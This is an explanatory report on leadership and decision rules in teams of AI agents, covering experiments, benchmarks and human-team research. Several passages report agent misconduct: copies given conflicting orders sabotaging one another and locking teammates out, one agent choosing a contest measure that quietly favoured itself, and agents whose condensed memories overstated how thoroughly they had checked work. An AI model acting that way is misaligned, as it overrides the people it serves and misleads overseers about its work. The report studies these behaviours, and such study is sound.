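Specialisation does not appear to have caused the failures. When Shu and colleagues removed the information about agents' different roles, success on the 35 tasks fell from 54.3 to 45.7 per cent. Agents that have to pass materials along a chain need to know who does what. But the benchmark can't show how leaderless specialists would do in general, because some of its tasks already name a leader. It also can't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do, since the four main models were smaller or older.

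### Building software together

Agents work as peers much more easily when they don't depend on one another's results. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They could talk in a shared forum and choose where to look, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million.

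About half of the team's findings were outside the areas where the independent agents had been told to look. Within those areas, the two methods cost about the same per flaw, but only 12 of the flaws were found by both. The agents in the team had also built tools and begun to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. If one agent missed something, the others could still continue.

The agents had less freedom to work separately when they built a game. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. It told some teams only to form groups and work together. It gave others a list of the groups they needed, such as programmers, artists and play testers. In a third version, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

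Neither the prescribed roles nor the chief executive made much difference. The games ran at the wrong speed for people, and their interfaces were almost impossible to understand. The experiment is a weak test of leadership, because every version was so bad that a leader's contribution would have been hard to see. The chief executive also ran on the same model as its team, so it was probably no better than they were at judging what makes a game enjoyable.

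The choice of model made a clearer difference. With 80 agents, teams running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to add code to the shared program), respectively, but merged only a small fraction of them. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. A team could look busy opening new proposals while the shared program hardly changed, much as the agents in the computing-budget experiment let jobs run that would never finish.

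Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This can prevent arguments, but somebody still has to make the parts work together. Of the models Anthropic tested, only Sonnet 5 both merged at a high rate and did substantial work on shared files. Anthropic averaged these figures over the three sets of instructions, so they do not show whether a chief executive helped agents merge their work.

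### Three agents with incompatible orders

Even the best method of merging code can't satisfy contradictory orders. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The copies did not initially know about one another, but they soon discovered that someone kept undoing their work. With every model tested, the agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage.

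Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time, and recorded how the conflicts ended. In some runs, one agent shut the others out. In others, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce.

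The unresolved runs are among the clearest evidence that agents with conflicting objectives can stall. They differ from a failed vote because nobody had told the agents that they needed to make a joint decision. None of the teams had a leader. Anthropic also did not test three agents with the same target language, so there is no baseline for how often copies would get in one another's way by accident.

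A truce doesn't always settle the original question. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, repaired the damage and asked a person to intervene, but the company still didn't know which language its program would use. This may be the best result the company could get, since the agents had no authority to decide which user's order to follow.

Some Mythos 5 teams did choose, by agreeing to compare the speed of their three versions and keep the fastest. The losing agents gave up the languages their users had requested. Before one such contest, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned that it would probably win and looked for measures that would seem fair to the others. Choosing the measure gave it an advantage similar to setting the order of votes. The three users might not all have accepted the result.

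The high rate of truces also hides some earlier aggression. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out its teammates, then restored their access and negotiated. Capability alone does not make an agent a better teammate, because a more capable agent can also impose its choice faster.

### Weeks of work in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have much longer to develop bad habits. The research initiative AI Digest runs this public project, in which 27 agents based on various models work eight hours a day. They share a group chat and usually spend one to three weeks on a goal, such as opening an online shop or reducing global poverty. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of what happened.

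Many of the problems began with memory. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent condenses it. Either step may keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it. An agent that made a quick check might later read that it had verified a document thoroughly. If it tells its teammates, they may build on the claim without checking it. A team can reach a false consensus this way even if no agent has withheld a relevant fact.

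The agents tried to compensate by writing guides for newcomers and recording lessons, but they didn't direct newcomers to the guides and later had to learn the lessons again. They didn't routinely search the Village's history even when they had a tool for it. A team can coordinate through a shared record only if its members consult it before they act.

The Village has also had elected leaders. According to a summary in AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, one election ended in a three-way tie, and the agents chose DeepSeek-V3.2 in an emergency runoff. They then spent three days on an interactive story, releasing four sets of urgent fixes that each introduced new faults, before it worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain mistakes. If it is accurate, the runoff prevented a stall over who would lead, but having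 a leader did not prevent the repeated faults.

Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site and cautions that it isn't a controlled experiment. It has no comparison village with the same models and goals but no leader, or with identical agents instead of varied ones. Its goals and members also change over time. Researchers can therefore use the Village to identify failures to investigate, but not to establish how common they are or whether specialisation causes them.

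### A thousand agents and one theorem

Long projects with many agents can succeed. In November 2026, a team of 1,000 agents, all running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, took 28.7 hours to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. It is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

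Anthropic had published the first complete formal proof two months earlier. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days, but only after several failed attempts in which they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University that kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could see which ones were ready to prove. A researcher occasionally stepped in to set priorities.

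*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the November run, in which the team had a leader but no Prove2Me or researcher to steer it. One agent had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the other 999 had instructions to expect work from it and ask it about anything unclear.

| Job | September proof | November proof |
| :- | :- | :- |
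| Setting priorities | Agents using the graph, with occasional direction from a researcher | The lead agent, starting from a list of statements written by people |
| Keeping track of the work | Prove2Me | A shared database |
| Checking proofs | Lean | Lean and an automatic grader |

The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. It replaced Prove2Me as the way to keep the team informed, although the agents had to organise the information themselves. They could also find one another's completed proofs in a shared code repository. Unlike the records in the AI Village, a claimed task was immediately useful, because other agents then knew not to start the same work.

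Lean had also checked the September proof, so neither project needed a vote on whether a proof was correct. An agent with an unusual but valid argument didn't have to persuade its teammates, and a faulty argument would fail the check even if most of them supported it. The sign-in team would have a similar advantage if it could run the company's tests on all three designs before choosing one.

The checker could not determine how to divide the theorem into manageable parts. People had done some of this in advance by giving the agents 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the necessary definitions and a one-sentence outline of the proof. They also supplied 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved. During the run, software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

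The second team used a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long. But the second team also had a newer model, more agents and some of the first team's results, so these figures do not show that its organisation caused the improvement. Martin does not report a matching run without a leader. The agents also shared one goal and ran on one model, so the project did not test whether a leader could reconcile specialists with different aims.

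A smaller project comes closer to a team of peers. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Ivan Vinogradov's theorem about sums of three prime numbers. The agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. As with the larger proof, they could use Lean to check whether each step was right. The teams building a fantasy game had no comparable way to check whether it was fun, which may partly explain why appointing a chief executive helped them so little.

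## When does appointing a leader help?

A team may need a leader for one job and not for another. In the November proof, the lead agent divided the work among the other 999 agents, but Lean checked whether each proof was correct. In the sign-in case, a leader could set priorities by announcing that security matters most this year. It could divide the work so that each specialist tests one design. If the agents all agreed on C within a minute, the leader could ask them to think again. If they still disagreed at the deadline, it could choose a design itself, which is the only one of these jobs that guarantees a decision.

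Teams seldom produce a leader by themselves. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports on 707 runs in which agents running on Qwen3.8-27B shared a forum. In 149 of the runs, agents gave named teammates at least eight instructions, but a single agent gave most of the instructions in only five of those runs. In one of the five, an agent split up the work, settled disputes and told each teammate which step to take next. The team's best score rose from 60 to 68 while that agent led, then to 73 after its last message, which was only the fourth-best result among ten teams of the same size.

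### Setting priorities and dividing the work

Paliskara and colleagues found that appointing a leader greatly improved how agents used a shared computing budget, because without a leader nobody had decided which jobs to drop. A leader barely helped with group bookings, where agents confirmed orders before reading their messages.

Dividing the work can help even if no agent leads. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, teams of up to five identical agents had 20 small programming tasks to complete, such as writing the functions of a maths library. The researchers assigned tasks to agents in advance in some teams, and let the agents in other teams claim tasks themselves and discuss who would do what.

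| | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose their own tasks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median delay caused by the slowest agent in a round | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The self-organised teams were typically slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote one another's files, started tasks before their prerequisites were finished, and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. But the teams lost less time to slow agents, because a faster teammate could pick up the unfinished work.

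The paper calls the first arrangement centralised, but it had no leader. The researchers knew in advance which tasks depended on which, whereas a lead agent would have to work this out and might get it wrong. The experiment shows the benefit of dividing work well, and a leader would bring the same benefit only if it divided the work equally well.

Some work leaves a leader little to divide. If agents can do a fraction p of a job at the same time, Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster n agents can finish it than one:

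speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel (p = 0.9), five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one, but if only 20% can (p = 0.2), the limit is 1.2 times. These limits don't include the time agents spend on messages.

Kim and colleagues tested lead agents. They gave every team the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent. In a led team, the workers reported only to the lead, while in a peer team all the agents debated with one another.

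| Tasks completed | One agent | Team with a lead | Peer team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Led teams did slightly better than peer teams on two kinds of task and worse on three. The kind of task mattered much more than whether the team had a leader. In the financial tasks, one agent could search the news while another read company filings. Making an item in Minecraft took a few steps in a fixed order, and the led teams used their budget on messages about unnecessary subtasks.

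The led teams differed from the peer teams both in having a leader and in not letting workers message one another. Kim and colleagues also tested a third kind of team, with a leader and some messages between workers. It scored 60.4 per cent on financial analysis, 34.6 per cent on planning and 51.1 per cent on software bugs, all within two points of the peer teams. So adding a leader to agents that could already talk to one another made little difference on those tasks.

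Kim and colleagues also use the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination errors caused. The factor was 4.4 for led teams and 7.8 for peer teams, and they attribute the difference to the lead checking results before combining them. This factor did not significantly predict how many tasks a team completed after they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. A lead that catches errors may therefore save work without improving the final result much.

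A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help at all. When one agent alone succeeded more than roughly 45 per cent of the time, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of the configurations on two further benchmarks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law. The office tasks are an exception, since peer teams did better there than a single agent that already completed 63 per cent.

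### Asking the team to think again

A leader can also control a discussion without taking a side in it. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) turns three theories of human leadership into short programs that manage teams of three agents. After each round, the program can tell an agent to explore another line of reasoning or to revise its answer. It can also accept the answer or combine the accepted answers into a decision. The program adds no answer of its own and cannot overrule the team, so it has less power than most leaders.

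The transactional leader accepts the team's answer once two of the three agents agree, and otherwise asks for revisions. The transformational leader announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore. The situational leader asks the agents to explore further before it closes the discussion if they disagree, or if they give the same answer for reasons that seem to conflict.

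All three agents ran on the same model and received the same question, but each had instructions to reason differently, for example by looking for counterexamples first. Each agent first answered alone. Kwak reused these first answers under every leader, so any difference between the final answer and a majority vote on the first answers had to come from what happened afterward. In another condition, the agents discussed the question without direction.

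Kwak tested the three leaders with three open models on four sets of questions: general knowledge, the most likely explanation for an event, social norms, and a mixture. Answers under a leader were clearly more accurate than the first vote in only two of the 36 combinations of leader, model and question set. Both were from Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the models, on social norms.

| Llama 4 Scout on social norms | Accuracy |
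| :- | :- |
| Vote on the first answers | 42.7% |
| Undirected discussion | 43.3% |
| Transactional leader | 43.0% |
| Transformational leader | 48.3% |
| Situational leader | 51.3% |

Kwak reports that only the situational leader improved on undirected discussion, by 8 points. With the transactional leader, results stayed within 1.3 points of the first vote in all 12 pairings, because two agents usually agreed at the start and the leader then ended the discussion.

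Reopening a discussion can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. In the 300 runs behind the situational leader's score, the first majority was wrong 172 times. The agents corrected 49 of these answers, but they also abandoned 23 of the 128 that had been right. The net gain was 26 answers, or 8.7 points over the first vote. In general:

gain over the vote = (share of majorities wrong × repair rate) − (share right × damage rate)

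Across all 12 pairings, teams with the situational leader corrected 14 per cent of wrong majorities and overturned 4.1 per cent of right ones. At those rates, reconsidering improves accuracy only if the first majority is wrong more than about 23 per cent of the time.

The damage could resemble the compromises in Pappu and colleagues' Moon task. One question was whether it is acceptable to feed pets leftovers against a vet's advice. All three agents first said no, which was the official answer. Their reasons contained words that suggested conflict, so the leader asked them to explore further, and all three switched to "it depends". On another question, the agents started with three different answers, one of them right, and again all moved to the middle answer.

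Kwak proposes that a leader of this kind helps when the first majority is often wrong, the agents can correct the error, and undirected discussion does not already correct it. Further tests varied these three conditions.

| Questions and model | First majority wrong | Repaired by undirected discussion | Repaired under situational leader | Leader's gain over discussion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
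| Social norms, Llama 4 Scout | 57% | 4% | 28% | +8.0 points |
| Social norms, Gemma 4 31B | 61% | 2% | 4% | −0.3 points |
| Disputed moral verdicts, Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 2% | 2% | −1.0 points |
| Ambiguous pronouns, Gemma 4 31B | 10% | 20% | 17% | −2.0 points |
| Competition maths, Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 41% | 28% | −5.6 points |

The agents were rarely wrong about pronouns, so a leader had few errors to correct. On the moral questions, the official answer was the verdict most members of an online forum had chosen, often by a narrow margin, and the agents could not work it out by reasoning more. Wrong answers to the maths problems were easier to detect, and the agents corrected more errors without a leader.

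Kwak's explanation of when a leader helps is a hypothesis, supported only by the first row, in which one weak model answered one kind of question. Across 24 settings, the leader's advantage in repairing errors had a correlation of 0.79 with its gain over discussion, but some of that correlation is built in because repaired errors count toward the gain. It is also hard to check in advance whether the conditions hold, since a company can't tell how often its agents' first majority is wrong without knowing the right answers. It could test the team on past decisions whose results it already knows.

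The timing of the intervention did matter. A program that chose among the same actions at random corrected less than 1 per cent of wrong majorities, compared with 13 per cent for the situational leader on the same questions. Kwak also replaced the program with a language model that coordinated the team in its own words, which is closer to how developers usually appoint a leader. This coordinator did not significantly change the accuracy of teams running on two of the models. On all four sets of questions, it made teams running on Gemma 4 31B less accurate than their own first vote, by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

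Kwak's agents had the same facts and the same goal, and every run ended with an answer. The study therefore doesn't show whether a leader could get specialists with conflicting orders to agree.

### Making the final ruling

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested a team of specialists whose leader did have the last word. Seven agents, including a neurologist, a radiologist and an anaesthetist, simulated a hospital department deciding what to do for 20 real patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. After the others had spoken, the leader could order immediate surgery, further tests or treatment without surgery. It could also postpone the decision or call for one more round of discussion.

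The chair ruled within two rounds in all 360 runs, and only one ruling postponed the decision. Bai and colleagues did not test a department without a chair, so nobody knows how many of these cases would otherwise have stalled.

The chair's decisions depended heavily on its instructions. The specialists' reports on each patient were identical in every run, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed.

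| Chair's instructions | Operate now | Patients with the same ruling in all three runs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No particular style | 57% | 50% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% |

The chairs differed mainly on when to operate, since even the avoidant chair intended to operate eventually in 88 per cent of runs. They differed partly because the autocratic chair was told to decide quickly. But when Bai and colleagues described only the chair's personality and gave no rules, the autocratic chair still operated at once in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for the avoidant chair.

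The last column could mislead a company that reruns its team to check whether the answer is reliable. A chair that nearly always orders surgery will usually give the same ruling again, whatever the evidence. If each chair had chosen at random, in the same proportions as its actual rulings, its rulings would have matched for 81 per cent of patients under the autocratic chair and 86 per cent under the avoidant one, close to the actual figures.

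One patient, a 75-year-old man who had trouble walking, had scans showing both a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The autocratic chair ordered neck surgery in all three runs and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later put in a shunt to drain the fluid. The simulated neurologist had reported the fluid but had not marked it as relevant to the decision about surgery. A leader without specialist knowledge depends on its team to judge what is relevant, and its authority does not help it correct their mistakes.

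A team could instead let its most confident members lead. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) describes a method in which a team that can't agree makes the most confident agent in each camp a leader, and the remaining agents respond only to these leaders. A mathematical result in the paper implies that choosing leaders this way brings opinions together fastest. This helps the team decide correctly only if confidence is a good sign of being right, and Bause and colleagues' results suggest that agents follow confidence whether or not it is.

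### Evidence from human teams

Psychologists have long doubted that every team needs a leader. Kwak draws on several "contingency" theories, which hold that a leader's value depends on the situation. Robert House argued in 1971 that leaders help by supplying something the team lacks. Steven Kerr and John Jermier added in 1978 that capable members and clear tasks can substitute for a leader. Kwak's most successful program comes from Paul Hersey and Kenneth Blanchard's 1969 situational theory, which holds that leaders should adapt to how ready their followers are.

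These theories fit most of the results with agents. A leader has nothing to add when the first vote is reliable or when a merge queue has a clear order of priority. But Kwak used the same theories to design the programs and predict the results. The theories also predict that leaders make no difference in most situations, so they easily fit a set of mostly null results.

The largest body of evidence on human teams is slightly unfavourable to hierarchy. *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (Lindred Greer and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of almost 14,000 teams. More hierarchical teams performed a little worse, with a correlation of −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The relationship was more negative in teams whose members had different skills, which is a reason to doubt that specialists have a particular need for a leader.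 Hierarchy was more useful when the task was ambiguous.

Greer and colleagues attribute the harm to conflict within the team. This may not apply to agents, which have no careers to advance. Their analysis is also about how unequal the members' power or status was, and a team can have one leader without being very unequal in other ways. It does not show what would happen if a deadlocked team appointed someone to decide.

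Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam describe appointing a leader as a trade-off, in a theory that Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand discuss in their study of agent managers. Peers who influence one another equally tend to agree on a vague average. A leader with firm beliefs can bring them to a sharper position, but the group may then stop looking for alternatives too soon. Bai and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which groups with directive leaders did consider fewer options and facts.

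### What a leader can cost

If members expect a leader to dismiss their objections, they may stop raising them. In Bai and colleagues' department, the deputy made 3.4 objections per run to a chair with no set style and only 1.0 to the autocratic chair. However, the deputy's instructions told it to soften its disagreement with the autocratic chair. When the deputy read only a description of the chair's personality, it made 3.0 objections, and the difference was not significant. There is therefore only weak evidence that agents withhold objections without being told to. A chair can also ignore the warnings it receives. The autocratic chair failed to address 72 per cent of the neurologist's warnings, compared with 50 per cent for the chair with no set style, but this difference also appeared only when the autocratic chair's instructions contained explicit rules.

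Letting a manager demand revisions can make a team's work worse. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams write market reports on 43 laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The manager could only comment in one version, but could send work back up to twice in the other.

A panel of language models rated the reports from the teams without that authority as clearer and slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness compared with 4.62. In the teams with that authority, the writers' first drafts were no worse than the other teams' reports, which suggests that the revisions lowered the ratings. The revised reports were no greater in length, but they contained 53 per cent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The theory that a leader sharpens a team's position implies the opposite.

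The managers with authority also read everything the team had written, while the other managers read only the latest piece of work, so authority was not the only difference. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and harms when it can only give opinions. Their experiment supports the claim about harm better than the claim about help, because both kinds of team did about equally well on the laptops' technical specifications, which software could check.

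A leader also simplifies communication, but it makes the team depend on one agent. Ten agents that all write to one another need 45 connections, whereas nine workers that report to a leader need only nine. But if the leader crashes, runs out of memory or misunderstands the task, all nine workers may wait or do the wrong work. Raft handles a crash by electing another server. A team of agents needs a similar arrangement, although an election helps less when the leader is working normally but is wrong.

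Such a leader can do harm without openly ruling on anything, for instance by choosing the order of votes. In the case where each sign-in agent had one private fact, a leader that had read only the shared brief would probably have favoured C too. It would need to ask each specialist what they knew before using its authority, and a peer could ask the same question.

Money is the easiest cost to measure. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both as single agents and as teams in which a lead could give work to up to five other agents at once.

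| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, led team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, led team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the first gain, of 7.3 points, was statistically significant. The most expensive teams cost five times as much as a single agent for an improvement that could be due to chance. They also took more than twice as long, because the lead usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together and then sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

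Vals AI did not test teams without a lead, so these figures show the cost of using a team rather than the cost of adding a leader. Most of the extra money went on the workers, each of which had to reread the specification and its own notes at every step. In the most expensive teams, the workers typically read 224 million stored tokens per application, while the lead read only 17 million. The other experiments give a better idea of how much a leader adds to token use. Kim and colleagues found that teams with a leader used about 6 per cent more tokens than teams of peers, and Agachan and colleagues found that giving the manager power to demand revisions raised token use by 51.5 per cent.

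Instead of a led team, a company could pay for a single agent that thinks for longer. GPT 6 Sol scored 89.0 per cent alone at maximum effort, about four points more than its led team at medium effort. The single agent cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long, so the team might still suit a company that needs results quickly.

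## Can shared rules do the work of a leader?

A team can end a discussion with a voting threshold, an auction or an order of priority instead of a leader's decision. Ordinary software can apply such a rule without putting any agent in charge. Some of these rules have worked well in experiments, though mostly with agents that shared a goal.

### How many members have to agree

Suppose each member of a team accepts a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. All n members then accept it with probability pⁿ. If the team needs only a quorum of q acceptances, the probability of success is the sum, for every k from q to n, of

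C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. With p at 0.8, the two rules give very different results.

| Team size | Everyone must accept | Two-thirds must accept |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 4 members | 41% | 82% (at least 3) |
| 8 members | 17% | 80% (at least 6) |

Under unanimity, every new member can block the proposal. The two-thirds rule allows one refusal in a team of four and two in a team of eight, so its success rate hardly changes.

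Real agents rarely vote independently. Copies of one model may accept or refuse together. If four agents each accepted 80 per cent of proposals and always voted alike, unanimity and a quorum of three would both succeed 80 per cent of the time. Specialists may instead object to different proposals. If each of the four refused a different fifth, somebody would object to 80 per cent of all proposals, and unanimity would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. A quorum of three would pass every proposal but overrule a specialist on 80 per cent of them, and this calculation doesn't measure how often that specialist was right.

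Whether votes are independent matters even more when they are repeated. If four agents voted afresh in each of six rounds, they would agree unanimously at least once 96 per cent of the time. But a security agent told to reject designs B and C will reject them in all six rounds. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes a trap for scammers' AI systems that exploits this by making equal agents with incompatible requirements argue until an outside limit stops them.

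Requiring unanimity is still common. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), agents in about a fifth of debate systems talk until they all agree on an answer.

A quorum can also fail when members have conflicting aims. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes tests in which three parties voted on changes to a rule they all used. Under a two-thirds majority, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the other two. Two parties also took turns passing opposite corrections, so the latest one always took effect. When the vote had to be unanimous and the parties' data contained errors, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 simulated cases. One party could also work out another's private limit to within one unit by making nine proposals and watching how the other voted.

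### Voting compared with reaching a consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) changed only the decision rule and kept the rest of the discussion the same. Three agents with different expert personas had up to five turns to answer a question. Under the consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when enough of them did. Under the voting rules, the agents talked for three turns and then voted on their separate answers. If the vote was tied, they talked for another turn and voted again.

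The study is one of the few to count how often agents with different roles run out of time. These figures are for MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Rule | Discussions still open at the limit |
| :- | :- |
| One vote each | 0.2% |
| Majority agreement | 0.5% |
| Two-thirds agreement | 0.5% |
| Points shared among the answers | 0.5% |
| Ranking of the answers | 1.0% |
| Unanimous agreement | 2.7% |
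| Approval of as many answers as an agent likes | 59.0% |

Approval voting failed because the agents were too agreeable. They often approved every answer, which produced a tie, and the software eventually had to use the first agent's answer. Making the agents choose between answers helped them decide more than a low threshold for agreement did. Requiring unanimity rarely caused a stall, but the agents' personas gave them no private facts and no reason to keep disagreeing.

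The effect on accuracy depended on the questions and the model. The table compares the average of the voting rules, excluding approval voting, with the average of the three consensus rules.

| Average score | Llama 3 8B, voting | Llama 3 8B, consensus | Llama 3 70B, voting | Llama 3 70B, consensus |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1% | 36.0% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
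| Graduate science (GPQA) | 29.7% | 31.0% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6% | 58.4% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8% | 28.4% | 59.6% | 60.9% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7% | 43.6% | 69.9% | 56.4% |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The largest difference behind that advice was on the murder mysteries, and it disappeared with the larger model. The small model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, so the difference is weak evidence about how the rules work. Voting had a large advantage with both models only on the reading test. Even there, consensus did better on questions the text didn't answer, and unanimity did particularly well. A strict rule may help when the right decision is to reject every proposed answer.

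Accuracy also depended on what the agents did before they decided. Normally, one agent proposed an answer and the others tended to improve it. When every agent had to draft its own answer first, accuracy on the multi-step questions rose by 3.3 per cent. It rose by 7.4 per cent when the agents saw one another's answers after each turn but could not discuss them.

In a related thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), one agent acted as a judge and chose the answer alone. The judge and the voting rules worked better on logic problems, while consensus worked better on questions that required knowledge. A vote could therefore do much the same job as a judge.

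### Is the discussion necessary?

A team that plans to vote could do so without debating first. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven test sets, and compared a vote on their first answers with several kinds of debate.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
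| Best result after a debate among equals | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best result after a debate through a central agent | 66.7% | 60.9% |

The vote beat every form of debate on average. Debates in which a central agent combined everyone's answers did worse than a single agent, so centralising a discussion is not a safe substitute for a vote.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three are right and two are wrong, and adding them makes the counts 6 and 4, so the agent is still right 60 per cent of the time. Any one debate may raise or lower this probability, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.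 By contrast, if five such agents answer independently and vote, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time.

The agents in this model are assumed to count answers and ignore reasons, and the conclusion that debate adds nothing follows partly from that assumption. Average accuracy in the real debates did barely change, which supports the model for these questions. The model would not hold for a hidden profile, where a teammate's message can contain the one fact that changes the answer.

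Giving the agents personas made a small difference. When they included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, debate scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4 per cent. On school maths problems, with another set of roles, the vote still scored higher than debate, by 93.7 to 89.0 per cent.

Later studies have not found a rule that works best everywhere. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three agents with expert personas decided whether a legal statement followed from articles of Japanese law. Consensus beat voting by about 3 to 4 percentage points with two models of 30 billion parameters or more, but lost by 2 to 4 points with two models of 8 billion. Some of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

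Nguyen and colleagues also added a rule to avoid deadlock. The agents first tried to agree unanimously, but at the turn limit a two-thirds majority was enough. When three agents answer a yes-or-no question, at least two will always give the same answer, so this fallback always produces a decision. It could fail for the sign-in team, whose three agents have three designs to choose from and could each choose a different one.

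### When to stop talking

A lower threshold lets a team decide sooner, but the majority answer may change after more discussion. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three agents answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, most of them answer 13, which is correct. A team that stopped at the first majority would have answered 17.

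Their protocol, Aegean, therefore adds a stability test. With a quorum of two and a stability requirement of two rounds, at least two agents must support the same answer in two consecutive rounds. In the example, 17 has a majority in the first round but loses it in the second, and the team finishes only when 13 keeps its majority in the third. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as other methods on four test sets because it stops waiting for slow agents once it has a quorum, and its accuracy was within 2.5 per cent of theirs.

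Aegean has an elected leader, an agent that collects the answers and passes them on. If it stops responding, the other agents elect a new one. But this leader doesn't judge the answers, so its work is clerical and a program could also do it.

Ruan and colleagues prove that the answers never get worse, assuming that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. They support this assumption with tests in which average accuracy rose or stayed level, but that can happen even when some individual answers get worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Ministral agents usually abandoned a correct maths answer after reading their teammates' work, and even a stable majority can be wrong.

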